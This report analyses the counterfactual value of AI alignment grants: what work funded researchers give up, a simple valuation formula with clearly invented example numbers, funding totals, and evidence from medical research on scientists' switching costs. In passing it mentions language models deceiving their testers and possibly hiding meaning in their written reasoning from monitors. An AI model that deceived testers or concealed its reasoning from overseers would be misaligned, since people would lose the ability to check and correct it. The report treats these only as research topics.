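# Where Researchers Funded by AI Alignment Grants Came From

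## Alignment grants and the work they displace

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. AI companies pay for some of the research on it in-house, and much of the rest depends on grants from philanthropic foundations, governments and sometimes the companies themselves. A large part of this grant money pays for people's time, which they would otherwise have spent on something else. How much a grant changed depends partly on what they would have done instead, which is much harder to look up than the size of the grant.

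The work a grant displaces depends on what the recipient would have done without it. Suppose a researcher named Hanna wins $150,000 to spend a year on methods for catching language models that deceive the people testing them. If she would otherwise have stayed at an AI company as an engineer, speeding up the training of its next model, the grant adds a year to alignment research and takes a year away from making AI more powerful. If she would have kept building weather models at a university, alignment research gains the same year and weather forecasting loses one. If she already had a secure salary at a safety nonprofit and would have kept working on a neighbouring problem there, the grant changes her project but adds no one to alignment research. The funder's records could be identical in all three cases, with the same name, amount, topic and resulting paper.

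Safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm. Alignment research is the part of it concerned with what the systems themselves try to do, rather than with, for example, preventing their theft. Capabilities work is research and engineering that mainly makes AI systems more able. Displaced work is what a funded researcher would have done in the same period without the grant, and its source is the category it belongs to: capabilities, another field, or another safety project. The unit of effort is the researcher-year, one person's full-time research for one year. A four-month fellowship is a third of a researcher-year, and a professor who gives a project one day a week for a year contributes a fifth.

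### Why people dispute the line between safety and capabilities

This report defines safety research by its purpose and capabilities work by its effect, so a single project can be both. People who agree on what a project does can still disagree about its main effect.

Research on long written reasoning is a good example. A language model can write out intermediate steps, its "chain of thought", before it answers a question. Models that do this solve harder problems, so AI companies train them to do it. A person or a monitoring program can also read the steps for signs that the model is misbehaving. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed "externalizing reasoning" among the 21 research areas in which it invited proposals. The funder wanted ways to train a model that is very weak in a single pass of computation "but much stronger when it reasons with long chains of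 thought", because small models that do more of their reasoning in plain language could be safer. An AI company could pay for nearly the same experiment to get a better product.

Whether the safety benefit holds up is itself an open research question. The same call invited work on whether models hide meaning in their written reasoning beyond what the words ordinarily convey. If they do, the gain in ability remains and much of the gain in oversight goes. There is a complication from the other side too. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), better AI capabilities had by early 2025 made experimental safety work more tractable, so even plain capabilities work has some safety effect. (Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety work, and went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025.)

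Any count of where grantees came from depends on how the observer classifies their earlier work. If an engineer leaves a company's reasoning team to work on readable reasoning under a grant, one observer will record a move out of capabilities work and another a move between two safety projects.

### A previous job is not the same as displaced work

Each version of Hanna's story assumes, for simplicity, that she would have carried on with what she was already doing without the grant. Real applicants have often started to leave their previous work before they apply.

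Coefficient Giving lists among its past grantees Alexandra Souly, who was a software engineer at Microsoft working on cloud automation. She took a course on AI safety from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and decided to change careers. The grant came after that decision. It let her quit without financial worry and paid for a master's degree. Her previous job was in software, beyond doubt. Her displaced work is less clear, because the funder's short account does not cover what she would have done with no grant. She might have stayed at Microsoft for good, or saved for a year and then gone, or found a safety job without the degree. (It is also a single case that the funder chose to publish, so it illustrates the distinction and is no guide to how common such cases are.)

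Suppose an engineer in this position gets two years of funding and would otherwise have started safety research six months later, living on savings. The grant then displaces half a year of software engineering and one and a half years of safety research. A survey that recorded only her last employer would count both years as displaced software engineering.

For experienced researchers too, the job they left may not be the work the grant displaced. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a career-advice organisation that Coefficient Giving funds, describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and got seed money for a new organisation. The grantmaker, Catherine Brewer, thought that a slower decision would probably have lost them, since "they both had other offers". Because they were leaving the lab either way, the grant displaced those other offers, and the guide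 does not specify whether they came from safety groups, AI companies or somewhere else. The guide also describes a grantmaker who flew abroad and persuaded a researcher to leave his corporate job to help run a safety organisation. In that case, the job he left was very likely the work the grant displaced.

Funders ask applicants about part of this. Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* was for cases where the money "would make a difference", meaning that the candidate could not otherwise find enough, or had found only money with significant restrictions. The Challenge Fund of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, seeks research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". That condition applies to the project, so a researcher can meet it while giving up a different safety project. BlueDot Impact set a looser condition for its *Career Transition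 Grants*. Applicants should explain what the money would change, such as whether they could begin sooner or work full-time, even if they could make the move without it. BlueDot comes closest to asking about displaced work, because the calculation for the engineer above mostly required a date and a number of hours.

Some grants fit none of the categories. A student who goes straight from a degree into a funded safety project has not left another field. The grant displaces the first job the student would otherwise have taken, which can only be guessed from what similar graduates went on to do. Listing the student under "computer science" would make it look as though computer science had lost a researcher. Other grants go to people who would otherwise have been idle, between contracts or after a layoff, and these displace almost no other research.

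BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* support both people who want time to explore and work already under way. BlueDot had made 1,181 of these grants by November 2026, worth about $3.5 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from Manifund, which also makes grants. The average grant was just under $3,000, enough for a few weeks of work at most, or for some evenings and a software bill. Grants that pay for evening work mainly displace leisure.

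### Whose time the money buys

Most funded researchers get their money through either a project grant to an established group or a fellowship, a months-long programme that pays and mentors people entering safety research.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call mainly paid for the time of people who could already do research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. A grant for a single project could cover the salaries of applicants and their collaborators for six months to two years. Other grants were for new professors setting up a laboratory, or for the general budget of a research organisation. Some funders restrict other spending. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work on cooperation among AI systems, will not pay staff costs for teaching and in 2024 capped overheads at 10%. The Alignment Project, an international fund, pays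 only for hours spent directly on the project and excludes training, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*.

A grant often buys the time of someone other than the applicant. A professor with a permanent post mostly keeps the same salary and uses the grant to hire a doctoral student or an engineer. The same is true of groups that use a grant to expand. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years to scale up, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Much of the work this displaces would have been done by people Redwood had not yet hired when the funder made its decision. The funder has also encouraged its grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talent. A raise adds research time only if it attracts or keeps someone who would otherwise have gone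 elsewhere, and the displaced work is then what they would have done there.

Fellowships pay newcomers for their time. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that pays $3,850 a week in the United States and takes people "regardless of previous experience". Applicants need neither a doctorate nor a background in machine learning, and each fellow gets about $15,000 of computing a month, according to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. Over four months, that comes to roughly $65,000 for the fellow's time and $60,000 for computing. More than 35% of past fellows went on to work on safety at Anthropic full-time. Anthropic's own researchers mentor the fellows, which presumably displaces research they would have done in those hours. The MATS fellowship, which began as a student side project, also pairs newcomers with mentors.

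The two routes partly overlap. Open Philanthropy's call encouraged applications from people who had "barely thought about" its topics, so a project grant can bring a newcomer into the field. BlueDot's Career Transition Grants go directly to individuals, with no host group or cohort. Manifund counts 95 of these grants by November 2026, totaling $5.7 million, or about $60,000 each.

### How much money there is

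80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient Giving alone now commits far more than that in a month, but its total for a given year depends on what is counted, and at least three figures for 2025 are in circulation.

The narrowest funding total covers technical AI safety research. Coefficient Giving's chief executive reported in a letter that it came to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024. A wider total adds security and fieldbuilding, which includes the courses, events and career support that bring people into the field. Coefficient Giving reports that this wider total was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects it to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

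The widest estimate is the roughly $400 million that outside observers tend to quote. Manifund gets $409 million by adding two public lists of grants: $324.3 million from Coefficient Giving's AI fund and $85.0 million from its fund for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* says the second fund supports work that cuts across AI and biological risks, including the effective altruism movement (a community that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources). So some of the $409 million has little to do with AI.

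| What the Coefficient Giving total covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46m | $157m | – |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| All grants on the two public lists | – | $409m | $287m by mid-October |

The public lists also omit some of the largest grants, which is partly why they show only $287 million for 2026, far short of a pace of $1 billion. Manifund names the $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, as one of the missing grants. The funder's own statement is therefore the better guide for 2026, though plans have changed quickly. In March the chief executive was still warning that AI giving might not increase dramatically during the year.

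Even the funder's own figure counts commitments, not research done in the year. Redwood's money covers two years. Another $68 million goes over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and mostly does not do alignment research.

Other funders are smaller but growing. The rows of Manifund's table add up to about $570 million from all listed funders in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Both totals count some money twice because some funders give through others, and several of the 2026 figures are uncertain. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate based on grants it had not published by November, in a programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on young people. The $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures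 are more reliable, since its own chart shows $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Recipients' announcements should not be added to these totals, which may already include the same money. For example, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group FAR.AI lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main backers, and all three are already in the table.

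Converting dollars into researcher-years takes some guesswork. At Anthropic's rates, a fellow would cost about $380,000 for a full year, including computing, so the $157 million that Coefficient Giving put into technical safety in 2025 would fund around 400 researcher-years. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few million dollars can fund dozens of people for multiple years, which implies roughly $100,000 or less per researcher-year, or 1,600 or more researcher-years for the same money. The true number is probably closer to 400, since much of the money goes to established groups with senior staff and large computing bills. Both estimates include the time of people who would have done safety research anyway.

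## How a grant's value depends on what the researcher gave up

A grant adds less than the full value of the research it paid for if the researcher would otherwise have done something useful. *Altruistic Organizations Should Consider Counterfactuals*, an early essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that if someone does X good in a new job and would have done Y good elsewhere, hiring them adds X − Y. One of its examples is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group. Some of the researchers it hired might otherwise have stayed in academia working on "relatively unimportant math problems", so Y was small for them. The institute also hired people who would have done a lot of good anywhere, and hiring them added only the good they did beyond that.

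Governments do the same subtraction. The UK government's guidance on judging spending proposals, *The Green Book* (2026), requires officials to compare each shortlisted option with "business as usual", meaning what would happen without the proposal. The Treasury calls the difference additionality. The UK Infrastructure Bank's *Additionality* quotes the definition as "a real increase in social value that would not have occurred" without the intervention.

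The forum essay predicts that subtracting the value of what a researcher gave up would change very few hiring decisions. The subtraction probably matters more for grants. A funder choosing between a fellowship for newcomers and a project grant to an established group is also choosing, often unintentionally, which kind of work will lose people.

### Building the formula

Let *g* be the value of the funded work in one researcher-year, and *d* the value of the displaced work in the same year. If nobody takes over the displaced work, the grant adds *g* − *d*. Often somebody does take over part of it, as when a company refills an engineer's post. Let *r* be the replacement rate, the share of the displaced work that someone else then does. Only the remaining share, 1 − *r*, is lost, so one researcher-year is worth:

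*g* − (1 − *r*) × *d*

Each source has its own *g*, *d* and *r*. To value a whole set of grants, a funder works out this figure for each source, multiplies it by the researcher-years from that source, and adds up the results. Dividing by the total researcher-years gives an average weighted by each source's share of the effort.

All the values have to be on one scale. It is convenient to set a typical year of funded alignment research at 1, so that *d* = 0.1 means the year of work the researcher gave up was worth a tenth as much. Someone still has to decide how many years of weather forecasting are worth one year of alignment research.

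*d* can also be negative. Someone who thinks capabilities work does harm, for instance because it leaves less time to make AI safe, will give a year of it a negative value. Subtracting a negative number increases the total, so the grant's value then includes both the research it pays for and the harm it prevents.

The formula follows the consequences for only one step. Whoever takes over the researcher's old work has also left something, and if an AI company refills its post with a safety researcher, the formula understates what is lost. It also assumes that nobody would have done the funded work without the grant. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a forum post by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, counts only 30% of a new researcher's contribution, since someone equally good might have filled the same safety job. The student called the figure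 "a judgment call, not a derivation of anything", and later endorsed the post only as an illustration, after a forecaster found errors in other numbers. This discount is separate from *r*, which concerns who fills the researcher's old job. If a grant mainly replaces one applicant with a slightly better one, *g* should be only the difference between them.

### An invented example

The numbers below are made up to show the arithmetic, and no survey or study stands behind them.

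| Source of the researcher-year | *g* | *d* | *r* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another safety project | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Another field | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Capabilities work | 1 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Suppose the funded work is worth 1 in each case. If a safety researcher leaves a project worth 0.8 and nobody picks it up, the grant adds only 0.2. If a researcher leaves work worth 0.1 in another field and half of it continues without them, the loss is 0.05 and the grant adds 0.95. If a researcher leaves capabilities work valued at −0.5 and the AI company replaces 80% of it, the grant prevents the other 20%, which is valued at −0.1, and so adds 1.1.

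Suppose two funds each pay for ten researcher-years. An insider fund gets six of them from other safety projects, three from other fields and one from capabilities work. Its total is 6 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.95 + 1 × 1.1 = 5.15. A recruiting fund gets two from safety projects, six from other fields and two from capabilities work, for a total of 8.3. Both funds could truthfully report ten researcher-years of alignment research, but the recruiting fund added about 60% more value.

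Most of that gap comes from drawing on fewer safety researchers, and very little from the work AI companies lose. A researcher's year taken from capabilities work is worth only 0.15 more than one taken from another field, because the company replaces most of the lost work. With *d* at −0.5, the value of that year ranges from 1 if the company replaces everything to 1.5 if it replaces nothing. Taking researchers from AI companies therefore has a large benefit only if the companies struggle to replace them.

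The gap also depends on the assumption that nobody continues an abandoned safety project. If others did half of that work, a year from another safety project would be worth 0.6. The totals would be 7.55 and 9.1, and the recruiting fund's lead would shrink to about 20%.

Misjudging which work a grant displaces matters as much as misjudging the value of that work. A software engineer who receives a two-year grant might have started safety research after six months without it. On these numbers, the grant is worth 0.475 for the half-year taken from software and 0.3 for the year and a half taken from safety work, a total of 0.775. A funder who assumed that both years would have been spent on software would value the grant at 1.9.

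### When reshuffling beats recruiting

In the example, moving people between safety projects looks like a poor use of money partly because *g* is unrealistically set to 1 for everyone. An experienced researcher may be stuck on a middling project because it was the one with funding. If a grant moves this person to a much better project, with *g* = 1.4 and *d* still 0.8, the year is worth 0.6. A newcomer from another field may have a weak first year while learning the subject. With *g* = 0.5 and the same small loss of 0.05, that year is worth 0.45, less than the experienced researcher's.

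The reshuffle beats funding this newcomer only if the new project is worth more than 1.25, or about 56% more than the old one. If the newcomer were fully productive from the start, the new project would have to be worth more than 1.75, over twice as much as the old one. Gains of that size are possible, but a funder should not assume them by default for its own favourite topics.

The comparison also depends on how many years it covers. The student's forum post put a new researcher's output at 0.3 of the field's average for two years, 0.7 for the next two and 0.8 after that. These figures draw on a 1989 study of Norwegian universities, in which the less productive half of the tenured staff produced about 15% of the output. Tenured Norwegian academics are only loosely comparable to people new to AI safety, so the schedule is useful mainly as an illustration. Over five years, the newcomer adds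 2.55 after subtracting 0.05 a year for the lost work, while the reshuffled researcher adds 3. They are level at 4.8 after eight years, and the newcomer is ahead from then on. This assumes that the better project keeps its advantage throughout and that both people stay. Someone who expects AI to do most alignment research within five years has more reason to favour moving experienced people than someone planning for twenty years.

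Newcomers also take up mentors' time. A mentor who spends half a day a week on one newcomer gives up a tenth of a researcher-year. If the mentor's own research is worth 1.4 a year, the lost research is worth 0.14, which reduces the net value of the newcomer's first year from 0.45 to 0.31.

The formula gives value per year rather than per dollar, so it doesn't count the newcomer's lower cost. If the experienced researcher costs $300,000 a year and the newcomer $100,000, the reshuffle yields 2 units per million dollars and the newcomer 4.5. This difference may matter little to a funder with more money than good applicants, but it should matter to one with a small budget.

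There is a less obvious argument for funding people who already care about the cause. A commenter on the forum essay about counterfactuals pointed out that it is hard to tell how well an analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell is doing, so a less committed analyst could leave out an awkward consideration that would make months of their own work irrelevant. Alignment research is often hard to check too, so commitment may raise *g*. It also tends to raise *d*, since committed people would probably have done something useful anyway.

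Some critics would even reverse the ranking. A commenter on the student's post believed that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development, and would have preferred more theoretical work. On that view, *d* is negative for some safety projects. If *d* is −0.2 and nobody takes over the old project, moving a researcher out of it is worth 1.2, more than recruiting from anywhere in the example. Likewise, if the funded project mainly helps companies sell AI, *g* is negative, and recruiting more people for it makes things worse.

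### When people disagree about the value of the lost work

Two people can agree on every fact about a grant and still put different values on *d*. Someone who thinks capabilities work is good for the world, perhaps because better AI speeds up medicine, might change *d* for capabilities from −0.5 to 0.5. A year from that source is then worth 0.9 instead of 1.1, slightly less than a year from another field. The insider fund's total becomes 4.95 and the recruiting fund's 7.9, so the recruiting fund's total is still much higher. The sign of *d* makes little difference here because the company replaces 80% of the work, but it makes a large difference for a researcher nobody can replace, whose year is worth 1.5 to someone who thinks capabilities work is harmful and 0.5 to someone who thinks it is beneficial.

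Valuing other fields more highly can weaken the case for recruiting even more. Suppose the newcomers come from vaccine research, and a year of that work is worth 1.5. If others continue half of the work, each recruited year is worth 0.25, and the total drops to 3.05 for the insider fund and 4.1 for the recruiting fund. If nobody continues it, each recruited year is worth −0.5. The insider fund's total is then 0.8, while the recruiting fund does slight net harm, at −0.4, even though it produces ten years of alignment research.

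Officials who follow the Green Book test this kind of dependence by calculating "switching values", the points at which an option would stop being value for money if an assumption changed. If other people do half of the work the researcher gave up, recruiting from another field becomes worse than reshuffling when a year of work in that field is worth more than 1.6, and harmful when it is worth more than 2. For capabilities work, with 80% replaced, the switching values are 4 and 5. The conclusion that recruiting beats reshuffling is therefore fairly safe for most fields, and least safe for highly valued research that few other people can do.

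Economists have had a similar argument about energy research, where governments fund clean technology but worry that it draws scientists away from other useful subjects. Popp (2003), in *ENTICE*, compared climate models that made opposite assumptions about this loss. William Nordhaus assumed that total research spending was fixed, so every extra dollar for energy research came out of research elsewhere. Buonanno and colleagues assumed no such loss, and in their model energy research even raised productivity in general. Popp found that this assumption greatly affected the estimated gains from climate policy and explained much of the disagreement between models.

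Popp thought the American data from 1972 to 1998 suggested that new energy research partly displaced other research. Each extra dollar of energy research was associated with an estimated 41 cents less of other research, but the standard error was 109 cents, so the estimate fits full displacement or none about equally well. *ENTICE-BR*, a later version of the model, explains that such losses matter because society's returns to research are high, so the displaced work was probably valuable too.

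Energy research has something like a negative *d*. Popp's later column, *Where does energy R&D come from?*, describes patents from 12 oil and refining companies. When the companies patented more alternative energy technology, they tended to patent less for refining and drilling. For anyone worried about climate change, the decline in refining and drilling patents is a second benefit, much like taking an engineer away from capabilities work. These are correlations, and Popp thought they partly reflected companies shifting to clean technology when it became more profitable.

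Popp also compared how often later patents cited the two kinds of patents, a common measure of how useful research turns out to be. Among the refiners, the displaced research was cited as often as the new research, so losing it was worthwhile only because of its effect on the climate. Similarly, capabilities work can be excellent science and still get a negative *d* from someone who fears its consequences.

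### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published models that quantify a similar subtraction. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* compared four ways of bringing students into the field. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). The model weights a professor's time ten times as heavily as a scientist's, and an engineer's or doctoral student's time one-tenth as heavily as a scientist's.

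"Research avenue relevance" is how much the Center values an hour of research on a topic relative to an otherwise similar hour on adversarial robustness. The Center gave a relevance of 10 to research on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) and 0 to topics with little bearing on AI safety.

For each participant, the model multiplies relevance by hours, ability, type of job, productivity, the chance of still working in AI and a 20% discount for every year of delay, and adds up the results over 60 years. The programme's benefit is the difference between the totals with and without the programme.

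The post starts with a simplified case in which a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. They would work on adversarial robustness with the programme and on topics of zero relevance without it. Ignoring delay, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars. If the students would otherwise have worked on safety topics with a relevance of 0.8, the programme would add only about 2.3 QARYs.

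These were the full results in 2023, along with two hypothetical grants that pay a researcher directly:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, 10 days for high school students | $9m | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
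| Scientist working on trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Doctoral student working on trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The Center had discontinued MLSS before it published these figures, and the student group was a composite of real ones. Most of the inputs were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought", and the Atlas organisers had been too busy to check theirs. High school students take so long to become researchers that the 20% discount, together with smaller adjustments for productivity and people leaving AI, cut the Atlas estimate about seventyfold. Participants from 2023 are still around university age, so nobody can yet check that estimate against their careers.

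The models subtract only the AI safety value of displaced work. Relevant safety research that participants would have done without the program lowers its estimated benefit. The post attributes the weak result for MLSS mainly to this effect, since the course made relatively little difference to how relevant its students' later research was. Displaced work in other fields counts for nothing, so the models treat a student who would have gone into cancer research the same as one who would have gone into advertising. The post describes no topic with negative relevance, so leaving capabilities work brings no extra credit. It also has no term for the replacement rate.

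The estimated value of funding the trojans scientist depends heavily on what the scientist would otherwise have done. The model assumes ten times the average ability on a topic of relevance 10, which gives 100 QARYs, and small adjustments for time and productivity reduce this to 84. All 84 count as a gain because the model gives the displaced work a relevance of 0. If the scientist would otherwise have worked on safety research with a relevance of 8, the gain would fall to about 17 QARYs, or 34 per million dollars, just below the 35 for the much less productive doctoral student. If the scientist would otherwise have done capabilities work with a relevance of −5, and others would have done 80% of it in the scientist's place, the gain would rise to about 92 QARYs, or 185 per million dollars.

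Disagreements about relevance can matter far more than that. The post estimates that a programme's final value could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which topics matter. In that case, the funder's opinion of the new research would matter more than any likely difference in where the researchers came from.

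## What it takes to make a scientist change subject

A funder rarely chooses directly how many of its researchers come from other safety projects, other fields or capabilities work. It announces a topic and a sum of money, and people decide whether to apply. They weigh the money against their switching cost, which is what a researcher loses by changing subject: months spent learning, papers they would otherwise have written, and a reputation that counts for less in the new field. Someone who already works on almost the same topic loses very little. A funding call should therefore attract researchers from similar topics first, and those from distant topics only if it offers enough to make up for their larger losses.

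This would be awkward for alignment funders, because the researchers whose work is closest to an alignment funding call are often already doing safety research. Those who are easiest to attract may therefore add the least by moving.

The most detailed evidence on how hard it is for scientists to change subject comes from American medical research. It can show how strongly the distance between subjects deters them, but applying its dollar figures to alignment requires a lot of care.

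### Calls on set topics in medical research

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds more biomedical research than any other organisation. Scientists propose their own ideas for much of this research, but the NIH also issues funding calls on fairly narrow topics, such as paediatric brain tumours or therapy for opioid abuse, and sets aside roughly $2–3 million for each. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how far scientists will change direction for money.

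Myers's appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* suggests that the NIH doesn't issue calls mainly on fashionable topics. If it did, the calls would seem to attract scientists who would have switched to those topics anyway. NIH staff told Myers that they used calls to fill "portfolio gaps", meaning areas where the agency had no active grants. Congress also asks for work on particular diseases, but a single call usually covers several topics, which dilutes Congress's influence.

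To measure distance, he compared the text of each call with the scientist's earlier publications. He used an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. The similarity of two documents *a* and *b* is a sum over all topics *j*:

Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*ⱼ(*a*) × *w*ⱼ(*b*), where *w*ⱼ(*x*) = λⱼ(*x*) × √(1/*f*ⱼ)

Here *f*ⱼ is how common the topic is in the whole literature, and λⱼ(*x*) depends on how often it comes up in document *x*. Two documents score highly when both often mention the same rare topics. For example, a shared mention of one unusual protein raises the score far more than a shared mention of "patients".

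The next step was to relate similarity and money to who applied. Rivals complicate this, because a generous call attracts more of them and some scientists then stay away. An analysis that ignored rivals would make money look less persuasive than it is. Myers first predicted every scientist's chance of applying from the size of the call and its similarity to their work. For each scientist, he then added up everyone else's predicted chances to get the expected number of rivals, and put that number into a second estimate:

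chance of applying = α + σ × similarity + φ × money + δ × expected rivals + error

The ratio φ/σ is how much similarity a scientist would give up for one more dollar in the call. The full version also allows for differences between scientists, years and NIH institutes.

About 140,000 scientists could have applied, and the data contain about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. The average chance of applying was 5.5 in 10,000. In one version of the model, the chance rose by 17.5 in 10,000 when the call was one standard deviation closer to the scientist's past work. It rose by only 4.1 in 10,000 when the call offered one standard deviation more money, and by 2.4 if rivals were left out of the model.

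Similarity has most of its effect at the very top of the scale. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, which is still closer than four-fifths of potential applicants. Calls attracted specialists, and being broadly in the right area made little difference.

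### The price of a small step

According to the working paper's abstract, reproduced in *The elasticity of science* (2018) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a later summary for a general audience, Myers wrote that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%.

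These figures probably reflect the same result. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), give an elasticity of about 0.1, so 1% more expected funding produces about a 0.1% change in direction. A fourfold increase is 300% more money, which at that rate produces a 30% change. An extra $1 million a year also comes to about $4 million over a typical NIH grant of four or five years.

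A step of one standard deviation is a fairly small change of subject. The appendix gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Three possible next projects, spaced one standard deviation apart, are a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses, all of which are still virology. Scientists' own proposals routinely vary by this much, so the price is for moving someone who would have preferred the closer project. The data include no move nearly as large as one from virology to language models.

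The $4 million is an expected amount, so a scientist with a one-in-five chance of winning would need a prize of $20 million. The average grant in one of Myers's comparisons was worth $1.9 million over its whole life. The money is a research budget, and most of it would pay for staff, equipment and overheads. Comparing $4 million with the $100,000 to $380,000 that a year of alignment research seems to cost therefore doesn't show that alignment funders are offering far too little.

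Comparing the NIH's calls with its open competitions, where scientists can propose almost anything they like, also suggests that switching costs are high. If changing subject were easy, applicants would move to the more attractive competition until the two were equally attractive. Instead, applicants to calls proposed work further from their past research, won more often and received more money. First-year awards from calls were about 9% larger than those from open competitions, or 22% larger when Myers compared awards made to the same scientist.

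That advantage should roughly equal the cost of moving, unless scientists dislike the topics for some other reason. Funding calls that fill gaps may well cover subjects that scientists find dull or risky, in which case part of the advantage compensates for that. A similar study of alignment would have the same ambiguity, because academics have at times avoided the field for reasons other than the effort of learning it.

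### What scientists did with the money

High switching costs make calls on set topics more expensive, but Myers concluded that the productivity of the scientists who pursued them may more than offset the extra cost. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. This part of the study covered about 34,000 applications, with an average fiscal year of 2004.

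Before the decision, applicants in both groups had published an average of about 17 papers as first or last author. Afterward, applicants to calls published an average of 10.3 such papers, and applicants to open competitions published 9.0. These averages include applicants who didn't win funding.

One estimate is that a targeted grant raises the prestige of the journals researchers publish in by 16%, and an open grant by 8%. That difference could easily be due to chance, and both figures are 7% once the model fully accounts for the applicants, their projects and the competition they entered. The advantage of targeted calls therefore seems to come largely from who applies. For an alignment funder, this is mildly encouraging about *g*, the value of the funded work, though papers and journal prestige are weak measures of whether research makes AI safer.

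It is less clear how long the change of direction lasts. In his 2019 summary, Myers wrote that winners' output and direction both changed only temporarily, with the effects fading after four to five years. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019), an account of the working paper for the American Council on Science and Health, likewise described many researchers going back to their earlier interests when the money ended. Yet the 2024 slides give "yes" as the answer to whether redirections are persistent. The earlier statement is more specific, so a cautious funder would not count on a recruit from another field staying for decades. The comparison between a newcomer and an experienced researcher depends heavily on how long the change lasts, since the newcomer in that example pulled ahead only after eight years.

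### The pivot penalty

Part of scientists' reluctance to change subject, even when offered money, may be a sound expectation that their research would be worse. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Hill and colleagues measured how far new papers and inventions departed from their creators' earlier work, and found that impact declined as the distance grew, an effect they call the pivot penalty.

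In the terms used for valuing grants, a pivot penalty lowers *g* for people from distant fields but doesn't change *d*, the value of the displaced work. The newcomer whose first year was worth 0.5 instead of 1 is a hypothetical example of this penalty. Recruiting from distant fields can still be worthwhile, but the case for it then depends more on the newcomer improving with time.

Some of the penalty may come from how science gives credit. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review commissioned by The Unjournal, a reviewer of an earlier version of the study praised the data but thought the study under-explored the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also raised other explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields in the analysis.

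These objections matter more for alignment than for an established science. If changing subject only delays recognition, an early citation count would undervalue the people who do it. An outsider might also bring a method that few alignment researchers know how to use, so the work is useful well before many people cite it. That would not help newcomers who are slow because they have a lot to learn, and there are probably many of them.

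### Larger and longer grants

Funders could try to get scientists to change subject by offering more generous grants with fewer conditions. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested this with a survey experiment on 4,175 American professors from all the main fields. They offered each professor an imaginary grant for any research project, with the amount varying at random from $100,000 to $2 million and the length from two to ten years. The professors then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

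| Change | Share of professors choosing it |
|---|---|
| Make ongoing projects larger | 61% |
| Take on riskier projects | 53% |
| Work faster | 36% |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% |

Going from the smallest grant to the largest raised the share of professors who chose to expand ongoing projects by about 8 percentage points. It also lowered the share who chose less related projects by about 5 points, but this effect was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of effects tested (p = 0.12). Longer grants had no clear effect on whether professors chose new directions, but they did make tenured professors more willing to take risks.

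Myers and Tham suggest that starting something new may need scarce inputs, such as a new postdoctoral researcher with the right skills. A small grant is enough to explore an idea, but the shortage of these inputs soon limits what a large one can do. Extra time was also worth little to professors, who on average would give up only about $57,000 of a grant of nearly $800,000 for one more year to spend it.

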